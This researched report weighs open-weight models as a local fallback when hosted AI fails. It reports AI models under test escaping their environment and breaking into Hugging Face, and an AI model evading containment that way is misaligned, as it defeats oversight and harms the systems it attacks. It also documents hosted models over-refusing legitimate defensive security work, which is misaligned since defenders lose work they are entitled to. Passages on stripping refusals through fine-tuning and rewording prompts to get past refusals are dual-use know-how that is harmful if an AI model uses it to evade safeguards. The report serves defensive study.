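# Open-weight models as a fallback when hosted AI refuses or fails

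## Hosted models, open-weight models and why a fallback might be needed

Most organisations that use a large AI model use a hosted model, which runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. A hospital that drafts discharge letters with a hosted model, for example, sends each request to those computers over a network. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. An operator, meaning an organisation such as a hospital, a utility or a security team whose work others depend on, can keep an open-weight model ready on hardware it controls as a local fallback, for use when the hosted model is unavailable or unsuitable. A local fallback takes money and staff time, so each operator has to decide whether it is worth having. People also disagree publicly about this use of open-weight models, because those who want to do harm can download the same files.

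### Weights, and what running a model means

A large AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of small connected calculating units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, software feeds the network huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of files containing the weights.

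Running the model, called inference, is a separate and far cheaper step. A computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's request into numbers, passes them through the model's layers and produces an answer piece by piece. This can be done without a connection to the developer, but it requires suitable hardware, and the largest models need a great deal of it.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which adds a chat window, web access, links to other software and often a filter for harmful content. ChatGPT, for example, is a system. An operator that downloads weights gets only the model and has to find or build the rest.

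Developers can give different levels of access to a model. Some keep it within the company. Others offer it through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some of these providers also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. In all these cases, the provider keeps the weights and can switch the service off. Once the weights are available for download, the provider cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running.

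A model can be available both as a hosted service and as open weights. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions to its hosted Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. The company still planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. Organisations with enough hardware could then run the model themselves instead of waiting for access to Moonshot's service.

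Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. The phrase comes from software. Young (2026) recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s believed users had the right to run a program, study and modify it, and pass on copies of the original or their own version. These rights depend on having the source code, the instructions a programmer edits. The equivalent for AI is less obvious, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* grew out of this difficulty. When work on it began, nobody had a clear answer to what "the preferred form to modify an AI system" would be.

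The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the training code and the training data, or a full description of the data where the law prevents sharing it. Open-weight releases usually leave both out, so the recipient can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or find out exactly what it learned from. This hardly matters to an operator during an outage, but it matters more beforehand, when someone has to decide whether to trust the model.

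Hosted and open-weight models also differ in their licences. Some open-weight licences restrict who may use the model and for what, so a hospital's lawyers will want to read them. These terms do much less to restrain users who are willing to ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

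### Where a request can stop

A refusal is a decision by a model or its provider not to carry out a request. Providers build refusals into the model's training, a filter around the model, and the customer's account. Together these make up the provider's guardrails.

The developer first trains the model to decline certain requests, so the tendency to refuse is in the weights. This tendency can vary between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT‑6 Astra model describes training that lets the company make refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and extend them to more "dual use" subjects, which have both harmless and harmful applications.

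The filter is software separate from the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block the answer when they detect something potentially harmful. Anthropic sets them to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely to be benign so that they miss fewer dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To the user, such a block looks like the model refusing.

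Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as the request itself. A harmless question about a log file can therefore be blocked because of what the log contains. In Anthropic's own apps, many blocked requests go automatically to a less capable model. Customers who connect their own software through the API have to set up that switch themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops there.

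Account-level restrictions are the least targeted of the three. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to the company's most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. If the customer has not labelled its requests with an identifier for each user, the whole organisation may lose access because of one person's activity. A separate OpenAI help page describes a milder measure, in which OpenAI responds to a series of flagged requests by applying extra checks to everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. Customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for every customer, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive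 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, the provider's filter and account checks no longer apply, because they ran on the provider's computers. The model still has its trained refusals, which are part of the downloaded weights. A security team that expects a local model to do whatever it asks may discover otherwise in the middle of an incident, so it is worth testing the model in advance.

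Trained refusals are, however, much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a hosted one, as Bengio and colleagues note, because anyone who holds the weights can train them further. This can also happen by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A hospital that adapts a model to its own style of notes could therefore unintentionally make it less cautious. Without a hosted provider, nobody outside the operator is watching for misuse by its staff. If the operator wants a filter or a record of who asked what, it has to set these up itself.

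### Three arguments for keeping a model ready

*Continuity.* Suppose the control-room staff of an electricity company use a hosted model to search thousands of pages of switching procedures and equipment manuals. If a storm cuts the network link or the provider has an outage, they have to search by hand on the night they have least time for it. A model on a server in the building keeps working as long as the building has power. Tse and colleagues list places without reliable internet access among the natural uses of open weights. A local copy also protects against withdrawal, because a provider can retire or suspend a hosted model but cannot delete a file from the company's server. However, if the server fails, the company has to repair it, and a machine that nobody has switched on for a year is unlikely to be reliable in a storm.

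*Confidentiality.* A hospital wants summaries of psychiatric notes, but its rules do not allow the notes to leave the premises. A local model can summarise them on site, whereas a hosted model would require sending them elsewhere, whatever the contract promises about their handling. Unlike the argument about storms, this one applies every working day, so the hospital would use its local model routinely and find out early if it did not work. That would make it a much better prospect as a fallback for other tasks than a model kept only for emergencies.

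*Independence from refusals.* A security team investigating a break-in has to show the model the intruder's commands and malicious code, which closely resemble preparation for an attack and can trigger a filter. Hugging Face, a large host of downloadable models, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that providers' guardrails blocked its analysis of this kind and that it then completed the work with an open-weight model on its own machines. The company advises defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

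Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, makes a broader case for open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, that relying on a handful of closed models creates "single points of failure", and that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity as of October 2026. An operator that switches to its fallback should usually expect a weaker model than the one it has lost.

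### The case against open weights

Nearly all the features that make an open-weight model useful to a defender also make it useful to an attacker. Either can run it without a provider's permission, without leaving a trace on anyone else's computers, and without a filter blocking requests. An attacker can also remove any remaining refusals with further training.

No one can recall an open-weight model once it is released, since such models, as Özcan and colleagues put it, "come with no undo button". Bengio and colleagues say that removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, but that a determined person will find a saved copy. If researchers discover after release that a model gives real help with something dangerous, the provider of a hosted model can change its filter for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model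 can publish a corrected version that people intent on misuse have no reason to install. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* treats such misuse as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders along with the weights.

Tse and colleagues also observe that after releasing the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. They add that one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the result with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, which makes this admission hard to dismiss.

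In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3, one of Z.AI's open-weight models, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A defender could use the same ability to decide which fix to release first, and an attacker could use it to break in before the fix arrives.

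The central question is whether broad access helps defenders or attackers more, and the open letter is optimistic that it helps defenders. Anthropic replied directly in a July 2026 statement, rejecting the idea that broad access necessarily favours defenders and calling it at least as likely to favour attackers. Its example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when things go well. Any advantage defenders may have in computer security would not carry over to biology.

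One answer, from Tse and colleagues, is that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the hospital would need the same resources to run such a model. Another answer is that attackers already have other tools, so the relevant measure is marginal misuse risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what attackers could do without it. Bengio and colleagues accept the concept but warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. Commercial interest does not help to decide between the arguments, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software on which open-weight models run.

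### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

Debates about "open weights" cover two decisions. The first is an operator's choice whether to download a model that already exists, and the second is a developer's choice whether to publish the weights of its next one. A government may decide whether to allow that publication, or on what conditions. Evidence about one decision often has little relevance to the other.

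If a model's weights have been public for six months, a hospital's decision whether to download them neither helps nor hinders attackers. Even if the case against open weights is entirely correct, it gives the hospital no reason to go without the model. The hospital needs to know whether the model is good enough for its tasks and safe to run, and whether the protection a fallback provides justifies the cost. It would take on a new responsibility only if it altered the model, for instance by removing its refusals, because the altered version would be worth stealing.

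In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to this proposal in its statement, arguing that a ban would do nothing about misuse because the people likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. It asks instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, when a decision can still make a difference.

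A developer who releases a model's weights makes them available to everyone and cannot take them back, but a developer who keeps them closed can still release them later. Tse and colleagues discuss the benefits of openness at length but say that these do not settle whether any particular frontier model's weights should be public. A security team's good experience with a local model is a reason for other teams to get one, but it is weaker evidence that a more capable model should be released. That decision should weigh the risk the release would add against what the new model would give hospitals, utilities and defenders beyond the models they can already download.

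How useful a local copy remains over time depends on whether developers keep releasing weights. If they stopped, operators could go on using the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind the hosted models each month, and behind attackers who had found a way to use those models.

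## Estimating how often hosted access fails

An operator can lose access to a hosted model because of a technical outage, overload, the model's retirement, suspension of the operator's account, a dispute over how the model may be used, or a government order. For each cause, the operator needs a rough estimate of how many times a year it occurs and how long the loss lasts. Multiplying the two gives the average hours lost per year. Providers publish a lot about outages but much less about the other causes, even though the longest losses of 2026 were not outages.

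The usual measure is availability, the share of time the operator can use the service for the task at hand. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.5% availability means about 44 lost hours. A single 19-day suspension lasts 456 hours and lowers the year's availability to about 95%, even if nothing else goes wrong.

### What the status pages record

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a public status page with a log of incidents and an availability figure for roughly the last 90 days. The table uses Anthropic's status page for 10 June and 26 August 2026, OpenAI's page for December 2025 to March 2026, and Notebookcheck's article *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* for OpenAI's September figures. The last column shows the hours a customer would lose in a year at the same rate.

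| Service | Period ending | Availability | Hours lost per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 103 |
| Claude app | 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 56 |
| Claude API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 73 |
| Claude API | 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 47 |
| ChatGPT | March 2026 | 99.91% | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 32 |
| OpenAI APIs | March 2026 | 99.99% | 1 |
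| OpenAI APIs | 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 5 |

Failure rates change quickly. The Claude app's failure rate nearly halved over the summer, while ChatGPT's rose fourfold from a low base, so a single 90-day figure is a poor forecast for a year.

These percentages can also flatter the service. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that OpenAI separates major outages, which hit most users, from partial ones, which hit a smaller group, and counts a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 of a minute. For one day, with T_M minutes of major and T_P minutes of partial outage, the calculation is:

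availability = 1 − (T_M + 0.3 × T_P) / 1,440

Chu and colleagues apply the same discount to Anthropic's API, which had 1,675 minutes of outage between July 2023 and August 2024, all of it partial. This reduces the total to 502 minutes, or about eight hours, but a customer affected by every outage would have lost 28 hours.

Counting incidents has the opposite problem and overstates how often access fails. *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), from Pingoru, a company that tracks status pages, lists between 22 and 43 OpenAI incidents in each month from April to October 2026. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) lists between 13 and 54 a month for Anthropic from April to September. Its *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) shows at least one API incident open during 54% of the hours in June and 40% of those in July, yet OpenAI's own uptime figure for a period that includes most of both months is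 99.94%. Many incidents affect only one feature or a few customers. In November, for example, Anthropic had an incident open for almost three days because some people, mainly new customers, could not sign in to its iPhone app with an Apple account. An operator should therefore count only the incidents that involve the model and the connection it uses, at hours when it would have been using them.

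Chu and colleagues collected the public incident records of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. The median incident was resolved in about an hour, and more than 90% ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day. Of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents still open after ten hours, about four in five lasted more than 24 hours. The counts are small and include minor faults, but an operator whose model has been down for ten hours should not assume that it will be back within a day of failing.

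The provider is unlikely to help much with that judgement. Only about 6% of the incident reports included a later explanation of the cause, and many left out the stage at which engineers had identified the problem. Failures peaked on weekdays between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, so the day shift at a California utility would have experienced more of them than the yearly percentage suggests, and the night shift fewer.

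Switching to another model from the same provider sometimes helps. In an incident on 5 June 2026 that hit several Claude models, Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 after two hours and 21 minutes, according to Anthropic's log.

### When providers fail together

If two providers each had 99.5% availability and failed independently, both would be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' incident logs that ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. That is about seven times the overlap expected in a whole year. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because OpenAI said its fault affected only some users, and failures that cluster in US working hours will sometimes coincide without a common cause. Still, staff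 at Duke University had to post notices about two of the services that morning.

The causes remain unclear. OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), apologised to unnamed companies that rent computers from it. Anthropic is one of its customers and agreed in May to use the whole capacity of a Memphis data centre whose chips SpaceXAI owns, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The first reports of problems with Claude and Grok came within minutes of each other, so a shared cause is plausible for those two, but neither company has confirmed it, and CircleID reported that nobody had demonstrated a shared upstream failure. Google logged no incident for its Gemini model that day.

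The older record is more reassuring, though less so than Chu and colleagues suggest. They found no correlation between providers' outages and concluded that one provider could serve as backup for another. But their tables show that ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of all days. The two companies' APIs both had outages on only one day, and this figure is more relevant to an operator that connects its own software. Seven days is too small a sample to show whether the outages are correlated. The data also ended well before Anthropic started renting computers from a competitor, so they don't reflect any shared risk from that arrangement.

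Suppliers outside the AI industry can also take several services down. In November 2025, a fault at an outside service provider made OpenAI's websites unreachable for about three hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in ChatGPT* (2025). A year later, a failure in Microsoft 365 stopped Claude from reliably reading customers' mail and calendars for more than 24 hours, according to Anthropic's log. Claude still answered questions. A local model that depended on the same mailboxes would have had the same problem, so the operator's list should include the model and everything it needs.

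### Limits, retirement and suspended accounts

The incident log sometimes shows overload, such as the four minutes of overload errors Anthropic recorded on its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models on 10 November 2026. Providers also prevent overload by setting rate limits, which cap how much each customer may send in a given period. A customer who reaches the cap gets no answers, even though the status page shows everything working, so an operator can find its own lost hours only in its own logs. Anthropic's May deal for the Memphis chips was partly meant to raise these limits for its programming tool, according to Ji in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. An operator should also compare the cap with its busiest day, because a security team that uses a tenth of its allowance in a normal week may need all of it during a break-in.

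Model retirement is the easiest loss of access to plan for because providers normally announce it in advance. The gap lasts from the day the old model stops until the operator approves a replacement, and it can be zero if testing starts early enough.

Account suspension is harder to estimate because it barely changes average availability across all customers, even though availability for a suspended organisation is zero. According to Pingoru, Anthropic reported on 7 October 2026 that it had wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limit, which cut them off from its API and several other products. Before relying on a provider, an operator can ask how long an appeal takes and whether anyone will answer at night, then use the reply to estimate how long a suspension would last.

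### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two then disagreed over its terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

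In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in their government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In March, Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's action while the case went on (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In late August, she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second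 designation, ruling two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That ruling left restrictions in force, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

A defence contractor that used Claude to check maintenance records had no part in this dispute, but it faced months in which a court might restore or remove its access at short notice. Switching to a different provider would have helped, since OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, but switching to another Claude model would not, because the designation covered Anthropic as a company. A local model has a clearer advantage when most providers' terms prohibit the operator's work, because a second hosted provider may then refuse for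 the same reason as the first.

Disputes can also arise between an AI company and the supplier of its data centres. When SpaceXAI leased its Memphis data centre to Anthropic, Musk reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

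### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive prohibiting access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

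The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile users could get round Fable 5's safeguards, and they were concerned more broadly about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A report by Amazon researchers triggered the restrictions. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

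Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern and called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the reported technique was narrow, and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later tested the claims and found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. This is strong evidence that the Amazon report did not reveal a new danger, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. It does not address the government's broader worry that someone might find a more serious technique.

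On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some web pages wrongly give 18 June. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

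When the service came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. As conditions of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions, a power that Sobhan notes some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

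The case is weaker evidence for keeping a local model than it first appears. Anthropic's other models stayed up throughout, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without buying hardware or signing a new contract, and other providers' models were also available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which was too soon for a hospital to depend on it. The most exposed customers were those whose software moved to the newest model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, singles out this risk. The firm adds that a company should check its data rules, its promises to customers and its validation procedures before moving work to a substitute. For a regulated operator, those checks could take longer than the switch.

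The case shows that a government can cut off a leading hosted model in an evening, without notice, and keep it unavailable for weeks. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular AI model. An order covering all of a provider's models, or all models above some level of ability, would rule out the easy remedy. Such an order is plausible, because OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request in the same month. Under such an order, a model already on the operator's own server would be much more valuable than it was in June.

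Anthropic's published uptime figures hardly reflect the suspension. On 26 August, the page's 90-day period still included all 19 days of the suspension, but it showed 99.36% uptime for the Claude app. Counting the suspension as downtime would have put uptime below 80%. The published figure is accurate for the app because the app was running, but it is useless to anyone who needed Fable 5.

### Putting hours on the list

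Suppose a hospital fills in the list as follows. The frequencies are illustrative guesses, and the lengths are loosely based on the cases above.

| Loss | How often | How long | Average hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | 15 times a year | 3 hours | 45 |
| Overload and rate limits | 20 times a year | 1 hour | 20 |
| Retirement | Every 2 years | None, if a replacement is ready | 0 |
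| Account suspension | Once in 10 years | 3 days | 7 |
| Dispute over terms | Once in 20 years | 90 days | 108 |
| Government order | Once in 10 years | 19 days | 46 |

The total is 226 hours, or availability of about 97.4%, but the hospital will probably never see a year like that. In roughly three years out of four, none of the last three losses happens and availability is about 99.3%. In a year with a long dispute, availability is about 75%.

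The largest entry has the least evidence behind it. If the hospital estimates one dispute every 40 years instead of every 20, the average falls by 54 hours, more than all the technical outages combined. The hospital's own experience will not settle the question, because three years without a suspension rules out only a rate higher than about one a year (at 95% confidence). It is better to try several frequencies and see whether the decision changes.

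Outages and government orders have almost the same average in the table, 45 and 46 hours, but they call for different preparations. Staff can usually put off discharge letters during a three-hour outage, but not during a 19-day suspension. For a control room in a storm, even three hours may be too long. A local model that takes a day to set up would be ready too late for almost all outages but would cover nearly all of a 19-day suspension.

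## Testing whether hosted models refuse defensive work

The hospital's list of lost hours does not include refusals. If a hosted model answers every question except those about a current break-in, the security team cannot use it to respond, and no status page will show the problem. Refusals are harder to count than outages because they depend on what the operator asks. The published evidence consists of one well-known incident, one sizeable study of older models and a few newer figures, so an operator will need to run its own test.

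### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about four and a half days. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, too many to piece together by hand. They needed to work out the order of events, identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face gave the job to AI agents running on hosted models. The agents had to send those models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

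The company's first account, on 16 July, did not name the models. A more detailed account on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes the engineers as writing that the guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an investigator takes it apart to see what it did.

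The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. They used a quantised version, which stores the weights with fewer bits and so needs less memory. The intruder had cut its messages into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. With GLM-5.2's help the team deciphered most of them, according to the detailed account excerpted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Reproducing the intruder's key turned up four times as many stolen secrets as an ordinary search of the logs, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face says the whole analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days.

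David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against guardrails, and told the providers about its experience.

The incident shows that leading hosted models can refuse urgent, legitimate work by a competent team, but it gives little indication of how often this happens, because teams whose hosted model did the work had no reason to publish anything. The account also comes from the victim, and noze pointed out in July that no outside investigator had confirmed it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, runs a business built on open models and has spoken against restricting them, as Forlini notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). This doesn't suggest the refusals were invented, but a second case from a company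 with nothing to gain would strengthen the evidence.

Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that did the work. "Hours instead of days" compares AI with people working by hand, and Opus might have been even faster if it hadn't refused. Both named hosted models come from Anthropic, so the case also doesn't show whether another provider's model would have done the work.

*The safety penalty* (2026), by the network company Cisco's security research group, Talos, claims that the switch delayed the response but gives no figure. It also points out that Hugging Face could change models at short notice because its business is hosting open-weight models. An electricity company with no suitable server and no staff who had run such a model would have needed far longer, and might well have gone back to reading the log by hand.

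### A study of 2,390 student prompts

The best source for a refusal rate is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from someone with a legitimate purpose. The models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its prompts, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

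The refusal rate varied much more by task. It was 43.8% for system hardening (locking down a computer's settings), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for incident response. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

When students said they were authorised, using a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), models refused 21.8% of prompts, against 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust these statements because attackers make them up. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Judging by the published percentages, only about 130 prompts contained a statement of authorisation, and about ten of those also contained an attack-related word. That combination had the study's highest refusal rate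 (50%). When the researchers rewrote refused prompts without the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, or roughly ten fewer refusals. They do not report resending the original prompts, some of which might have succeeded on a second try. Operators should try their requests with and without the statement to see which works.

The study is also limited more broadly because all three models date from 2024 and each prompt was a single question, whereas an investigation is usually a long exchange. The study detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including "I can't help", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A good explanation of a virus might contain either of the last two and be miscounted as a refusal.

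Three authors checked 200 responses by hand. They labelled 35% of them refusals, while the phrase search had labelled half. The two methods agreed on 80% of the responses, which means about 35 of the 100 that the search flagged were not refusals. The real refusal rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones, and false alarms seem most likely in malware analysis. The ranking of tasks is more believable than the exact percentages.

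Two findings complicate the lesson people usually take from Hugging Face. One is Llama's 6.6% refusal rate. Even if some of those responses were wrongly counted as refusals, the open model did refuse some students' requests. For example, it declined to write a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a training exercise, then answered in full when the researchers reworded the request slightly. An operator running Llama on its own server would have met the same refusals.

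Log analysis drew no refusals, although hosted models blocked that same task at Hugging Face. This is partly because of how the researchers sorted the prompts. A program assigned each prompt to the first matching task on a list, and log analysis came last, so a question about malware found in a log counted as malware analysis. The prompts left under log analysis were probably closer to questions about how to search a log, whereas Hugging Face sent the log's contents, including the attacker's code.

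The name of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will refuse it. Campbell and colleagues got a similar result when they trained software to predict the refusals. Software that used only attack-related words and statements of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Software that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. Avoiding a few alarming words will sometimes help, but defenders whose questions closely resemble an attacker's may get the same refusal however they word them.

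### What newer models refuse

Providers have tightened their guardrails since 2024 as their models have become better at hacking. OpenAI's safety report for the GPT-5.6 family, *GPT-5.6*, says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that these safeguards can also hinder harmless users.

OpenAI has also published refusal figures for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these requests. The same model without its cyber filter, which OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, answered 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less, answered 95%. Removing the filter raised the share answered by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the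 refusals on these requests came from the model's training. The requests involve offensive techniques, so a hospital's security team would be refused far less often in an ordinary week.

The balance may differ for everyday defence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says removing the filter helps with incident response and investigations. An operator that gets a refusal should try to find out whether it came from the filter or the model, because a provider can lift a filter for one customer much more easily than it can retrain a model.

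TechTarget describes a small exercise by the threat-detection company ExtraHop. Its staff asked AI agents to investigate an attack on a flaw in Windows' DNS software, which translates website names into network addresses. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked for signs of an attack in progress. Most completed the job once the staff described the problem as unusual network behaviour and set out the steps. One major model refused every version of the request. ExtraHop gave no numbers and sells security products, but its exercise is closer to a real investigation than a test that asks a single question.

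Security professionals complain that the same request may get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days, even after a provider has verified them, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026).

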